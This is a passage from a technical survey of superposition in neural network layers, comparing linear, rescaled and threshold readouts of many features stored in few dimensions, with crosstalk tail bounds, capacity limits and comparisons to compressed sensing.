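The eigenvalues also show where the tied readout goes wrong. A perfect readout would multiply every pattern of feature strengths by 1, but the tied readout multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. For independent, mean-zero features of variance s, the expected squared error is the sum of $s(\lambda - 1)^2$ over all n eigenvalues. On a tight frame, this sum has two parts:

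$$s(n-m) + s\,m\left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right)^2 = s\,\frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The first part comes from the n − m patterns with eigenvalue zero, which are absent from the hidden vector. The second comes from the other m patterns, which the readout scales up by a factor of n/m. With 4,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the first part is 3,000s and the second is 9,000s.

A better linear readout can avoid the second cost. Let it measure each feature i along a direction $v_i$ of its own choosing, so that the readouts are $V^\top W x$, where V has the $v_i$ as its columns. The matrix $V^\top W$ still has rank at most m, so it must send at least n − m independent patterns to zero, and each of them costs at least s. The smallest possible error is

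$$s(n-m).$$

A readout reaches this by returning the surviving patterns at their true size and discarding the rest, which makes $V^\top W$ a projection. Shi and colleagues note that on a tight frame, the tied readout's error is n/m times the best untied error.

The minimum, s(n − m), is the same for any arrangement of directions that spans the hidden space, so random directions reach it as well as a tight frame does. The untied readout undoes the uneven amplification of the surviving patterns, so the spread of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum no longer affects the minimum.

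The arrangement does affect how the error divides among features. Borobia and colleagues describe this through the leverage of each feature,

$$h_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i,$$

a number between 0 and 1. Under the best untied readout, the error on feature i is $s(1 - h_i)$, so $h_i$ is the share of its variance that the readout recovers. The leverages always add up to m. A layer can give m features a leverage of 1 and the rest a leverage of 0, or it can give every feature m/n, but it cannot raise the total.

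Borobia and colleagues compare readouts under a different rule, which requires each readout to return its own feature at full strength. Measuring crosstalk alone requires some such rule, because shrinking the whole readout reduces the crosstalk along with the signal. Under this rule, the least crosstalk on feature i is $s(1/h_i - 1)$, and the total is at least s·n(n − m)/m, the same minimum as for tied readouts. The total reaches that minimum exactly when all leverages are equal. In seven random sets with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension, it was at most 0.05% above the minimum. Since random directions come this close to the Welch bound under such a readout, finding that a trained network's features do too does not show that training arranged them well.

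### Rescaling the tied readout

A simpler repair keeps the tied readout and multiplies it by a single factor a. If the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others add up to q, its expected squared error is

$$s\left[(1-a)^2 + a^2 q\right].$$

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking the readout and the second is the remaining crosstalk. The error is smallest at a = 1/(1 + q), where it equals $s\,q/(1+q)$. For random directions, q averages (n − 1)/m, or about n/m, and for a tight frame it is n/m − 1. The errors per feature are therefore

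$$s\,\frac{n}{n+m} \ \text{ (random)}, \qquad s\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) \ \text{ (tight frame)}.$$

The tight-frame value is the best that any linear readout can do, because all the surviving patterns are too large by the same factor and one rescaling corrects them all. With random directions, the factors differ from pattern to pattern, so a single rescaling leaves some error behind. In units of s, the errors per feature are:

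| Features per dimension (n/m) | Random, tied | Tight frame, tied | Random, rescaled | Tight frame, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.909 | 0.900 |

A readout that always reports the feature's mean has an error of 1 in these units. At all of these ratios, the tied readout beats this baseline with rescaling but not without it. The rescaled readout's advantage shrinks as the layer becomes more crowded.

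For unit-length directions, 1/(1 + q) is what Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1/2 for a feature in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. Under the assumptions here, it is also the share of a feature's variance that a tied readout recovers with the best scale for that feature.

According to a forum comment, the random-direction formula for features that are on with probability p and otherwise off is pn/(n + m), and it depends on the directions only through their mean squared overlap, 1/m. Assigning each feature to one randomly chosen neuron gives the same average error, because two features then overlap completely with probability 1/m and otherwise not at all, so their mean squared overlap is also 1/m. Some features share a direction under this assignment, but squared error under a linear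 readout is no worse than with thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

The same comment compares random directions with a layer that uses dedicated neurons to store m features exactly and outputs the constant p for the others, which gives an error of p(1 − p)(n − m)/n per feature. Because of a sign error, it predicts that the two strategies tie at p = 0.2 for 100 features in 50 dimensions. Setting the two errors equal actually gives pn² = −(1 − p)m², which no probability between 0 and 1 satisfies. At p = 0.2 the errors are 0.133 for random directions and 0.080 for dedicated neurons, and adding the best constant offset to the random readout lowers its error only to about 0.107.

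### What linear readouts cannot do

With a linear readout, superposition never achieves a lower loss than dropping features. Storing m features perfectly and discarding the rest has a loss of s(n − m), which is the minimum, and a tight frame with the best readout only matches it. If some features matter more than others, keeping the m most important ones is strictly better than sharing the dimensions equally. This explains why the toy model of Elhage and colleagues stopped showing superposition when they removed the ReLU.

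A linear readout also cannot take advantage of sparsity. Borobia and colleagues show that its expected squared error depends on the features only through their second moments, which are the average products of pairs of strengths. Making features rarer lowers s, but the fraction of variance lost stays at 1 − m/n on average. In the smallest case, with two on-or-off features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues find that the best linear readout recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the recovered share approaches 100% as p goes to zero.

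These limits can look worse than they are, because squared error sums small errors over many inactive features. In an equiangular tight frame with many features per dimension, every off-diagonal entry of G is only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe G as approximating the identity matrix entry by entry. But its eigenvalues are n/m and 0, far from the identity's, which are all 1.

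In the benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, random directions and unit strengths give a typical crosstalk of about 0.21, which is small enough that a threshold at one half would usually separate active features from inactive ones. But each feature is active so rarely that its variance is only about 0.002, while the crosstalk has a variance of about 0.044, so the tied readout's squared error is about 21 times the feature's variance. The best rescaling multiplies every readout by 0.045, which reduces the error but turns an active feature's 1 into 0.045 and recovers less than 5% of the variance. A linear readout has to shrink signal and crosstalk by the same factor, whereas a threshold or a ReLU can remove small values and keep large ones.

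## When does a sum of overlaps behave like Gaussian noise?

Both the typical size of the crosstalk on an absent feature and the shape of its distribution affect how often it exceeds a threshold such as one half. Noise models usually assume the distribution is Gaussian. The justification for this assumption depends on whether the directions or the inputs vary, and it is weakest for the rare large values that cause errors.

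### The variance of the sum

Suppose feature i is inactive and k other features are active with strengths $v_1, \dots, v_k$. If $u_j$ is the overlap of feature i with the j-th active feature, the crosstalk is

$$\eta_i = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_k v_k .$$

Under random placement, each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/m. Assume also that the strengths are independent of the directions. Squaring the sum gives k squared terms $u_j^2 v_j^2$ and many cross terms such as $u_1 u_2 v_1 v_2$. The cross terms average to zero because different active features have independent overlaps with feature i, each with mean zero. Each squared term averages $\mathbb{E}[v^2]/m$, and therefore

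$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta_i) = \frac{k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{m}.$$

If feature i is itself active, only k − 1 other features contribute.

The formula uses the mean of v² rather than the variance of v because even a constant strength produces noise when it multiplies an overlap of unpredictable sign and size. For strengths uniform between 0 and 2, the mean of v² is 4/3, so 50 active features in 1,000 dimensions give a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.22 for unit strengths. Guo and colleagues use the same product but replace 1/m with the Welch bound, because they assume that training spreads the directions as evenly as possible.

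The sum behaves like a random walk in which each active feature adds a step up or down. In 1,000 dimensions a typical step is 0.032. Fifty such steps in the same direction would add up to 1.6, but with random signs the sum typically ends about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ steps, or 0.22, from zero.

The crosstalk has a mean of zero when averaged over random directions. In a single network with positive strengths, however, a feature's overlaps may not quite cancel, which leaves an average offset of $p\,\mathbb{E}[v]\sum_{j\neq i} w_i\cdot w_j$. For random directions, its typical size is $p\,\mathbb{E}[v]\sqrt{n/m}$, or 0.016 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with 50 active on average and a mean strength of 1. Guo and colleagues trained models whose feature directions all had the same length and found an average overlap of −1/(n − 1). No set of unit vectors can have a lower average, because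 the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. With that average overlap, the offset in the same example would be −0.005. The bias can cancel either offset, so both Guo and colleagues and Cowsik and colleagues set the mean to zero.

### Redrawing the directions

If we fix the active features and their strengths and redraw the random directions many times, the crosstalk is nearly Gaussian however few features are active, because each overlap is nearly Gaussian and so is a weighted sum of independent overlaps. With one active feature of unit strength (k = 1), the crosstalk is a single overlap. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is −6/(m + 2), or about −0.006 in 1,000 dimensions. With 50 active features of equal strength, the excess kurtosis is one-fiftieth as large.

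The Gaussian shape comes from the number of dimensions. A readout is an inner product, which is a sum of m products, one per dimension. The central limit theorem, under which sums of many small independent terms are approximately Gaussian, can therefore apply to the sum over dimensions instead of the sum over active features.

This form of the argument predates the work on superposition in trained networks and comes from vector-symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as random vectors and a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors. Tony Plate's *Holographic reduced representations* (1995) is an early example. To test whether a set contains a symbol, one takes the inner product of the sum with that symbol's vector, and the other symbols contribute crosstalk. Plate and, later, Gallant and Okaywe found that retrieval accuracy scales linearly with the number of dimensions. In *Theory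 of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), Frady, Kleyko and Sommer applied the central limit theorem over the m dimensions and obtained a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{m/k}$ for k stored vectors. Their theory matched simulations and predicted better performance than the earlier analyses had. A later version, *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018), extended the theory from symbols to real-valued inputs, where each readout is the true value plus Gaussian noise, as in the models of superposition.

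*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact result for Gaussian feature directions with k active features of unit strength. The hidden vector h depends only on the active directions, so the inactive ones are independent of it. Conditional on h, the readouts of all inactive features are exactly independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $|h|^2/m$. Li and colleagues credit the underlying identity to Barron and Joseph's work on sparse superposition codes, a method for sending messages over a noisy channel.

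If the hidden vector h is unknown, the inactive readouts are not jointly Gaussian, because they all share the factor |h|. An unusually long h makes them all noisier. This effect is small for a fixed number of active features. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of h varies by only about 4.5%. The active readouts have mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/m, slightly more than the (k − 1)/m for unit-length directions, because the length of a Gaussian vector also varies.

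The exact result also applies within a single randomly placed network. On any one input, the readouts of its thousands of inactive features are independent draws from the same Gaussian, so their histogram is bell-shaped even if only one feature is active.

### Fixing the directions and varying the input

The crosstalk on one particular feature of a trained network is a different matter. Its overlaps with the other features are now a fixed list of n − 1 numbers, and the randomness comes from which features are active and how strongly. If they fire independently, the variance is

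$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) \approx \frac{pn\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{m}$$

for small p and random directions. This is the earlier formula with k replaced by its mean, pn, but the argument for a Gaussian shape no longer carries over.

Suppose a feature's overlaps all have size 0.032, half of them positive and half negative. With one active feature of unit strength, the crosstalk is either 0.032 or −0.032. With 50 active features chosen at random, the crosstalk behaves much like a sum of 50 coin flips. It then exceeds three standard deviations, in either direction, about 0.26% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

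If the fixed directions were placed at random, their overlaps are themselves bell-shaped, so the crosstalk can look Gaussian even for k = 1. Varying strengths make it less Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian overlap by a strength uniform between 0 and 2 gives an excess kurtosis of 2.4, but summing 50 such terms reduces this to 0.05. Guo and colleagues found that ten active features were enough for a close match. With 10,000 fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the simulated crosstalk followed a Gaussian with variance $k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]/m$, although trained directions gave a skewed distribution.

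The central limit theorem also requires that no small group of terms dominates the sum. To test this, Cowsik and colleagues took each row of the combined weight matrix in their trained models and divided the sum of the cubed absolute values of its off-diagonal entries by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a single entry accounts for the whole sum and $1/\sqrt{N}$ if N entries contribute equally. The largest ratio in any row fell towards zero as the models grew, which is good evidence that no small group of overlaps dominates.

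But this ratio leaves out the firing probability $p$, so it cannot show whether enough features are active at once. For rare features of unit strength, the ratio that the theorem requires is larger by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{p}$. With 10,000 random directions, the original ratio is about 0.016 at any sparsity, while the theorem's ratio is 0.23 when 50 features are active on average and 1.6 when one is. Adding more features does not reduce the theorem's ratio if the mean number of active features stays the same.

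### When the number of active features varies

The Gaussian approximation with variance $k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]/m$ applies to inputs with exactly k active features. Across all inputs, k varies, so the crosstalk follows a mixture of Gaussians weighted by how often each k occurs. This mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. If features fire independently with unit strength, the mixture's excess kurtosis is about 3/(pn).

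When an average of one feature is active, the crosstalk has an excess kurtosis of about 3, and 37% of inputs have no active features and hence no crosstalk. When the average is 50, the excess kurtosis is only 0.06, but variation in the number of active features, k, still changes the tail noticeably. In 1,000 dimensions, exactly 50 active features of unit strength push an inactive feature's readout above 1 about four times in a million. If k instead fluctuates around 50, as it does when 10,000 features fire independently, this rate roughly doubles. Most of the increase comes from inputs with 60 or 70 active features. Errors also cluster on these inputs because every readout is noisier there. Guo and colleagues therefore average over k in their loss calculation, and show that fluctuations in k raise the predicted loss.

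### Why the tail matters

Many readouts are correct only if none of thousands of inactive features produces a large value. Frady and colleagues calculate this for a memory that must pick the right symbol out of D candidates. The correct readout has to exceed all D − 1 others, so with equal noise on each, the probability of success is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+s)^{D-1}\,dz, \qquad s=\sqrt{m/k},$$

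where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For 50 stored vectors in 1,000 dimensions, s is 4.47. A choice between two candidates then fails 0.08% of the time, but a choice among 10,000 fails about 28% of the time. The variance is the same in both cases. What changes is that the largest of 9,999 noise values usually lies nearly four standard deviations above the mean, so success depends on the far tail.

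A central-limit argument is least reliable in the tail. The theorem makes the difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities small, but both are tiny there, so their ratio can still be far from 1. In the example with equal overlaps, the sum over 50 active features exceeds six standard deviations about 50 times less often than a Gaussian does. Large sums become more frequent when the number of active features varies, so the Gaussian approximation can either overestimate or underestimate the tail probability.

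Berry–Esseen bounds, which limit the error of a Gaussian approximation to a finite sum, do not settle the matter. *Gaussian Approximation for the Wireless Multi-access Interference Distribution and Its Applications* (2012) applies them to the combined interference from many radio transmitters. At x standard deviations from the mean, the error in the cumulative probability is at most

$$\chi\,\min\left(0.4785,\ \frac{31.935}{1+|x|^3}\right),$$

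where χ is the sum of the terms' third absolute moments divided by the 3/2 power of their total variance. It plays the same role as the ratio that Cowsik and colleagues measured. Signals of more uniform strength give a smaller χ and a tighter bound, and active features of comparable strength have the same advantage.

For 50 terms of equal size, χ is 0.14, so the error at 4.47 standard deviations could be as large as 0.05, while the Gaussian tail probability there is only four in a million. Reducing the error bound to that probability would take about eight billion equal terms.

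### A guarantee for finite sizes

For random directions, Enrico Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* bounds the tail of the sum directly, without a limit theorem. The proof assumes that the set of k active features is fixed before the directions are drawn, and that the features' strengths are at most 1 in absolute value and independent of the directions.

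The proof starts from the even moments of a single overlap u. For every whole number r,

$$\mathbb{E}[u^{2r}] = \frac{1\cdot 3\cdots(2r-1)}{m(m+2)\cdots(m+2r-2)} \le \frac{1\cdot 3\cdots(2r-1)}{m^r}.$$

The right-hand side is the corresponding moment of a Gaussian with variance 1/m. The odd moments are zero, so expanding the exponential in powers of u gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda u}] \le e^{\lambda^2/2m}$ for any number λ. Once feature i's own direction and the strengths are fixed, the overlaps are independent and their exponential averages multiply. Since no strength exceeds 1, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\eta_i}]$ is at most $e^{k\lambda^2/2m}$. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on the tail, and the choice λ = mt/k makes it as tight as possible:

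$$P(|\eta_i|\ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{mt^2}{2k}\right).$$

A distribution with a bound of this form is called sub-Gaussian. The result holds for any k, including k = 1, and at any distance into the tail. For 50 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the probability of crosstalk beyond ±1 is at most 9 in 100,000. The Gaussian estimate is about 12 times smaller, but it is not a guarantee.

Adding the bounds for all n features shows that every crosstalk stays below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

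$$m \ge \frac{2k}{t^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, t = 1/2 and δ = 1%, a width of about 5,800 is enough. Replacing the sub-Gaussian bound with the Gaussian tail gives about 4,800, so the guaranteed bound requires about a fifth more width in this case.

The probability δ is taken over random draws of the directions, but a network has only one set of directions. If the active sets are also random and independent of the directions, an average failure rate of 1% means that at most 10% of networks can fail on more than 10% of inputs. The guarantee does not cover active sets chosen based on the directions. Li and colleagues note that crosstalk for such sets can grow in proportion to k instead of $\sqrt{k}$.

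Vompa also tested the Gaussian estimate numerically, with 2 to 24 active features of unit strength, 512 to 4,096 features in total and widths from 64 to 512. Each setting had 40,000 trials, and a trial failed if the crosstalk on any feature exceeded the tolerance. As failures became rarer, the predicted rate converged to the observed one. Vompa left out settings with fewer than 100 failures, so the lowest failure rate in the comparison is 0.25%. With 4,096 features, this rate corresponds to a tail of about five standard deviations on each readout, so the test is stricter than it may appear from the failure rate alone.

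These tests used only random directions, built from random signs, Gaussian numbers or Laplace-distributed numbers and then scaled to unit length. The agreement therefore supports the Gaussian tail for random directions but not for trained ones. A theorem by Li and colleagues helps explain why the choice of random numbers matters so little. It covers a readout that tests whether two features are both active, in the case where only one is. For a wide class of random entries, the logarithm of the readout's error probability in this case is approximately −m/(16k) when m is much larger than k, the same leading term as for Gaussian entries.

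## How many active features can a threshold readout tolerate?

Suppose every feature has strength 1 when active and 0 when inactive. A threshold readout reports a feature as active if its tied readout exceeds 1/2. Crosstalk can cause a false alarm by raising an inactive feature's readout above 1/2, or a miss by lowering an active feature's readout below it.

### False alarms per input

With random placement and k active features, the crosstalk on an inactive feature is approximately Gaussian with variance k/m. The threshold therefore lies $\sqrt{m/4k}$ standard deviations above zero. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z, the expected number of false alarms on one input is

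$$(n-k)\,Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{4k}}\right) < n\,e^{-m/8k},$$

because Q(z) is less than $e^{-z^2/2}$ for positive z. The right-hand side falls to 1 when

$$k = \frac{m}{8\ln n}.$$

For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is about 11 active features. The number of false alarms rises steeply around it:

| Active features (k) | Typical crosstalk | Threshold, in standard deviations | Expected false alarms |
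|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 195 |

Going from 10 to 20 active features makes the crosstalk only 1.4 times as large but a false alarm about 700 times as likely. The forum post *Some costs of superposition* reached the same formula by wrongly treating a worst-case overlap as typical. In the derivation here, the logarithm comes from the number of features that could cause a false alarm, and the 8 comes from placing the threshold at one half.

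Li and colleagues prove that the limit is sharp for Gaussian feature directions and random active sets. As k and n/k grow, the probability that all n readouts are correct approaches 1 if the width is slightly above 8k ln n and 0 if it is slightly below.

A threshold of one half is not the best choice, though. Only k features can be missed, whereas n − k can cause false alarms. With 20 active features in the example, the expected number of misses is 0.003, compared with 20 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 2/3 brings the expected numbers to about 0.16 misses and 0.12 false alarms. Li and colleagues find that the best common threshold reduces the required width to

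$$2k\left(\sqrt{\ln k}+\sqrt{\ln n}\right)^2.$$

For 20 active features among 100,000, this is about 1,050 dimensions instead of 1,840. If ln k is much smaller than ln n, the reduction approaches a factor of four.

Variation in the number of active features raises the expected number of false alarms. If the 100,000 features fire independently with an average of 10 active, the expected number at a threshold of one half is about 0.6 per input, roughly 20 times as many as with exactly 10 active. Most of these false alarms come from inputs with 13 to 20 active features. About four in five inputs still have no errors, so the average is a poor guide to how often a readout fails.

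The same calculation shows that a low error rate per feature can still produce many errors per input. In the benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, when 34 features are active at unit strength, each inactive feature has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. With so many inactive features, that produces about 143 false alarms per input, four times the number of active features. Even the best threshold shared by all features would leave six or seven errors per input.

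### Random active sets with fixed directions

These estimates average over random placements, whereas Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee for one fixed set of directions, with only the input random. Each feature fires independently with probability p. For unit-length directions, the readout subtracts 1/2 plus the feature's average crosstalk, $p\sum_{j\neq i} w_i\cdot w_j$, and reports the feature as active if the result is positive. It identifies the active set exactly with probability at least 1 − ε if

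$$p \le \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and μ is the coherence, the largest absolute overlap.

For a tight frame, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals n/m, and the condition becomes

$$pn \le m\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

The mean number of active features can therefore grow in proportion to m/ln n, as long as the coherence is well below 1/ln n. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the tail of a sum of independent terms using their total variance and the largest value any one term can take. A nearly even spectrum keeps the variance of the crosstalk small on every feature, and low coherence limits how much any single active feature can contribute.

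The theorem confirms the growth rate, but its constants are too strict for the example. With 100,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and a 1% failure rate, it requires a coherence below 0.045, but random directions have a coherence of about 0.2. Even if the directions met the Welch bound of 0.031 exactly, the theorem would allow only about two active features on average. It covers 100,000 randomly placed features only above roughly 20,000 dimensions.

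Still fewer features can be active if the readout must recover accurate values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also double the output, which brings the values of active features back to about 1, and give a condition for every output to lie within δ of its true value. This condition replaces the bracket in the theorem with $\delta^2/(8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)) - \delta\mu/6$. For δ = 0.1, the permitted number of active features drops by a factor of at least 100.

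### Every possible active set

A stricter requirement is that the readout work for every set of up to k active features. The threshold must then lie between an inactive feature's highest reading and an active feature's lowest reading. The highest inactive reading occurs when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active, and the lowest active reading occurs when the other k − 1 active features are the ones with the most negative overlaps. For unit-length directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that such a threshold exists exactly when, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1. Sorting each row of the Gram matrix is enough to check this condition.

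In an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, for example, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, no inactive feature reads above 3/7 and no active one reads below 5/7. With four, a feature can read 4/7 whether it is active or not, so no threshold works for every set of four. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features where a threshold of 6/7 correctly separates active from inactive features.

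For any real equiangular tight frame with more than $m + 1$ directions, the limit is provably $\lfloor \lceil 1/\mu \rceil / 2 \rfloor$, which is about $\sqrt{m}/2$ when there are many features per dimension. The proof uses the fact that positive and negative overlaps are fairly evenly balanced in all but at most one row of the Gram matrix. An unfavourable active set can therefore consist of features whose overlaps all have the more harmful sign.

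For Gaussian directions, the guarantee covers active sets of size up to order $\sqrt{m/\ln n}$, and no threshold works for every active set once the size exceeds order $\sqrt m$. These bounds hold with probability at least 90% when n ≥ m ≥ 100. They are loose at realistic sizes. In the example with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, they place the limit between 1 and 107 active features. Applying the exact criterion to random directions gives a much better estimate. For a typical feature, the five largest positive overlaps and the magnitudes of the four most negative ones add up to about 1.17, so the limit is at most four.

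The gap between typical and worst-case sets comes from cancellation, which disappears if the active features are the ones that overlap most with a particular inactive feature. Each of those overlaps is about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)/m}$, and setting the sum of k of them equal to 1/2 gives

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{8\ln(n/k)}},$$

which is roughly the square root of the limit for random sets. In the example, the limit falls from 11 to about 3.

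Harmful sets are extremely rare. With four active features chosen at random, the chance of any false alarm in the example is about one in ten billion. The worst-case limit matters when harmful sets occur more often than they would by chance, for example because an adversary who knows the weights chooses the inputs, or because overlapping features tend to occur together.

### Why a threshold can avoid the linear error floor

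A threshold readout starts from the same values as a linear one, but it only needs each value to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Crosstalk of 0.1 on an inactive feature becomes exactly zero.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, compare linear and threshold readouts. A linear readout at full strength has a squared error of at least s(n − m)/m per feature, where s = p(1 − p) for on/off features that are active with probability p. With many features per dimension, this minimum is about pn/m, where pn is the mean number of active features. When n = m², a threshold at one half still identifies random active sets of size up to a constant times m/ln m, with a failure probability of at most $m^{-10}$ for large m. Borobia and colleagues caution that the two results use different success criteria and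 slightly different input distributions, since the threshold result fixes the number of active features and the linear result assumes that features fire independently.

Squared error allows a direct comparison of linear and threshold readouts for on/off features, since each wrong threshold output has a squared error of 1. With 100,000 independent features in 1,000 dimensions and 10 active on average, a linear readout at full strength has a total squared error of at least 990 per input. The best linear readout has an error of 9.9, barely better than the 10 from always answering zero. The threshold readout's error is about 0.6.

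This advantage depends on a gap between the possible strengths. If an active feature could have a strength of 0.05, no threshold could reliably separate it from crosstalk of 0.1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their analysis to on/off features for this reason.

Numerical evidence for the m/ln m growth is limited. In simulations at four widths, Borobia and colleagues estimated the largest number of active features that a threshold readout recovered at least 95% of the time. A multiple of m/ln m fitted the results with an R² of 0.988, but a straight line fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.964.

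The difference between the two readouts matters more when a network computes with superposed features over many layers. Borobia and colleagues use this difference to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. With a constant number of active features and ignoring logarithmic factors, a construction by Hänni and colleagues handles about $m^{3/2}$ features in a network of width $m$, while one by Adler and Shavit handles about $m^2$. At widths of 1,000 to 4,000, the second construction handles about 30 to 60 times as many features as the first.

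Hänni and colleagues keep the linear readouts approximately correct from layer to layer. Their correction step tolerates errors up to about $m^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$, but linear crosstalk is at least of order $m^{-1/2}$, so the step can work only up to n of about $m^{3/2}$. Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold after each stage, which restores exact zeros and ones before errors can build up. The $m^{3/2}$ limit comes from Hänni and colleagues' construction, and Borobia and colleagues do not claim that it applies to every approximately linear method.

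### Widths for other decoders

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error ε on every input with at most k active features. The map may measure each feature along a probe direction that differs from the direction that stores it. They prove that a width of order $k^2\ln n$ is enough, and that a width of order

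$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

is necessary, provided n is large enough compared with k³/ε².

The upper bound follows from random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so that k overlaps of the same sign sum to less than ε. The lower bound uses the n by n matrix that maps feature strengths to readouts, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Alon, if the rank is too low, any large enough group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem then implies that some feature interferes this strongly with at least 2k others. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, and an input that activates k of these produces an error above ε.

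The argument does not assume that feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions nearly coincide but a linear readout still works. They add one large vector to every feature direction and a second, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe direction. Each probe then has little overlap with the directions of the other features, which is all the readout requires.

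For on/off features and k below $\sqrt n$, Garg and colleagues prove that a threshold readout that has to work for every active set has the same lower bound on width as a linear readout, whatever the probe directions and thresholds. Adding a ReLU or another increasing function does not help, since it cannot reverse the order of two readouts. The threshold's width advantage over a linear readout therefore comes from requiring it to work only on typical inputs.

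Borobia and colleagues measured the corresponding limit in small trained networks with two features per dimension. For each feature, they used linear programming to find how many features could be active with at least one thresholded linear probe still correct on every input. When the networks were trained on the fourth power of the error, the limit for the hardest feature averaged 4.5, 6.0 and 8.0 at widths of 50, 100 and 200. Each doubling of the width raised the limit by a factor of about 1.34, close to the 1.41 expected if the limit grew as $\sqrt m$.

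Sparse optimization can handle every active set with far less width than a threshold readout needs. Among all feature strengths that would produce the observed hidden vector, it selects those with the smallest total absolute value. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that with suitable directions and a width of order k ln(n/k), this method recovers the exact strengths for every input with at most k active features. Because it estimates all features jointly, it can attribute crosstalk to the features that caused it. A layer that applies one linear map and a ReLU does not perform this joint estimation.

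The constants for typical active sets are known more precisely. Li and colleagues compare their thresholds with earlier results for sparse optimization, including the Lasso, which fits the hidden vector while penalizing total absolute strength. The table gives leading-order widths for 10 active features among 100,000.

| Readout | Active sets | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, errors below 1/2 | all | $16k^2\ln n$ (sufficient) | 18,400 |
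| Threshold at 1/2 | typical | $8k\ln n$ | 920 |
| Best common threshold | typical | $2k(\sqrt{\ln k}+\sqrt{\ln n})^2$ | 480 |
| Lasso | typical | $2k\ln n$ | 230 |
| Smallest total, nonnegative strengths | typical | $2k\ln(n/k)$ | 180 |

Most of the difference between the linear map and the sparse methods comes from requiring the linear map to work for every active set. On typical sets, the linear map with the best common threshold needs less than three times the width that sparse optimization needs.

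### Counting errors or forbidding them

One can require that the expected number of errors on an input approach zero, or only that the chance of any error does. The first requirement implies the second, but the second can hold without the first if errors come in large clusters. Li and colleagues prove that both need the same width when the layer reads single features with k fixed. The widths differ when many decisions reuse the same readouts.

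Suppose the next layer must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. It adds the two readouts and compares the sum with 3/2. Without crosstalk, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. The pairs that limit the width are the roughly kn pairs with one active and one inactive feature. Their sum is 1 without crosstalk, so the layer wrongly reports both features as active if the combined noise exceeds 1/2.

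The expected number of errors depends only on each pair's own error probability. We can therefore replace the noise on the pairs with kn independent Gaussian values of variance 2k/m without changing the expected count to leading order. The largest of these values is about $\sqrt{2k/m}\,\sqrt{2\ln(kn)}$. Keeping it below 1/2 requires a width of

$$16k\ln(kn).$$

The real pairs share only k active and about n inactive readouts. Their largest combined noise is the largest noise on an active readout plus the largest on an inactive one, or $\sqrt{k/m}\,(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln n})$. Keeping this below 1/2 requires only

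$$8k\left(\sqrt{\ln k}+\sqrt{\ln n}\right)^2.$$

If ln k is much smaller than ln n, the widths are about 16k ln n for a small expected count and 8k ln n for a small chance of any error. With the best common threshold for each goal, they fall to 4k ln n and 2k ln n, respectively.

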